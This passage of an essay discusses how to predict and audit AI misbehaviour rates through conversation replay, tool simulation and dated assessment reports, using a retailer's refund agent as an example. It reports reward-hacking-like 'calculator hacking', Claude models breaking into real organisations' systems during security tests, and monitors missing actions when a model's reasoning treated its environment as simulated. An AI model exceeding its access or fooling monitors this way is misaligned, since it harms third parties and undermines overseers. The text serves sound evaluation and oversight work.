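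The method looks more promising for finding problems than for measuring them. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before the model's release. This is only one example, and the behaviour is fairly common.

Observed rates of misbehaviour also need dates, because a rate that a company measures in a model's first week may be wrong by the tenth. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than between successive models. Edits to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain some of this variation.

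Using the same AI grader to produce both rates is another weakness. If the grader overlooks a subtle form of deception, the predicted and observed rates will both be too low and may agree perfectly. For some kinds of misbehaviour, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative as models improve. The retailer should have staff grade a sample of conversations.

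Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on the world. If version B replayed 1,000 conversations with working tools, it could issue real refunds. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses, and gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A model asked to tell a real record from a simulated one picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these resources, the figure was only 11.6%.

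### Private conversations and rare events

Privacy limits which conversations a company can replay. OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying information first. It also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and everything sent through the API. The retailer's agent uses an API, so even a very accurate prediction for ChatGPT might not hold for that agent. The retailer would have to replay its own customers' conversations, with personal details removed.

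Outside auditors usually have no private conversations to replay, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to publication. The average error was 2.44×, up from 1.75× with private conversations. The WildChat predictions correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that 95% of predictions from WildChat were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, a factor of about 11. An auditor could use such data to challenge a wildly optimistic claim, but not to tell whether a rate had doubled.

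Simulations can miss rare failures even when they use private data. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it (e^(−0.1)). OpenAI puts the detection limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that handled 100 million messages a day could have 500 failures a day. Researchers could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the bias, but this won't help if a new ability creates dangers that no old conversation would trigger.

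### When the testers are wrong about the test

A prediction can also fail because the testers were wrong about the test conditions. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to break into a practice system and find hidden information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

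Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that neither the company nor Irregular, the partner whose test environment it used, knew about the mistake. The earliest known incident happened in January, but Anthropic discovered the problem only in late July, when it searched about 141,000 test records after OpenAI disclosed a similar break-in. The search missed some tests that also had internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while collecting records for METR.

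It then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found all four known incidents and nothing else as serious. The known incidents served as a check on the search, but four are too few to show that it rarely misses anything.

Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had relied largely on a single defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks partners who test models with reduced security safeguards to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close human supervision. It also asks them to confirm that each task is solvable,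 because an agent that can't reach its intended target may look for another.

Anthropic also wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements that the model has no access. This is a sensible precaution, because an instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open and the model does have access.

A test can change while it is running, so checking it beforehand is not enough. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target another machine's network address, making the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model tried to end the test, but the command didn't work, and it tried to give up seven more times. A check that morning could have shown that the task was solvable. Anthropic therefore wants a monitor to follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout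 the test and stop it if the model goes outside its limits.

A monitor shouldn't rely entirely on the model's account of whether its environment is real. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But in another incident, the same monitor would probably have raised no alarm if the model had not written about the harm it had done. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would be safer than running it only one way.

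The retailer could make a similar mistake if the assessor tests its refund tool in a rehearsal copy of the service that an engineer has left connected to the real payment company. Before the test, the assessor could order a one-cent refund from the rehearsal copy to the retailer's own card and check that the payment company has no record of it. During the test, someone could watch the payment company's records for any refund from the rehearsal copy.

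Monitoring of AI agents at work can also have gaps. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found some in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The report was published in October and describes the monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July.

### What a report should record

Anthropic says that building alignment tests that give a representative picture of how a system will behave in deployment is an open research problem. Until someone solves it, an assessor should at least write a report that others can check against later events. The report needs to state the configuration, the access the assessor had, a prediction and the relevant dates.

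Some recent reports specify the limits of their access or the date to which their conclusions apply. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain at the start of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and that their review is relatively lightweight. The main conclusion of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) applies only to Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

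If a safety report concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low, that conclusion is hard to check afterwards, because a year without a catastrophe is likely even if the risk was 5%. Assessors can make the report easier to check by also predicting how often more common events will happen, such as a monitor stopping an agent from leaving its test environment.

For the retailer's move to version B, the record might look like this:

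| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Version B; hashes of the system prompt, tool definitions and memory; all permissions and filter settings; every known difference between the test copy and the live agent |
| Access | The assessor read the settings and logs and replayed 10,000 conversations, but could not inspect the provider's servers |
| Prediction | In July, 2 to 8 of every 1,000 answers about returns will contradict company policy, according to the attached grading instructions |
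| Date | Conversations from May; tests from 1 to 5 June; comparison with real use on 1 August |

If the assessor found 40 errors in the 10,000 replays, sampling error alone would give a range of about 2.9 to 5.4 errors per 1,000. The wider range allows for differences between the simulation and real use, which typically made OpenAI's predictions wrong by a factor of 1.5.

If the retailer then finds 12 errors per 1,000 in July, it can compare the live configuration with the record. If someone has edited the system prompt, drift may be the cause, and the retailer can test this by running the old and new prompts on the same conversations. If the configuration still matches the record, the retailer should check for unannounced changes by the provider and new kinds of customer questions before concluding that the test was a poor predictor.
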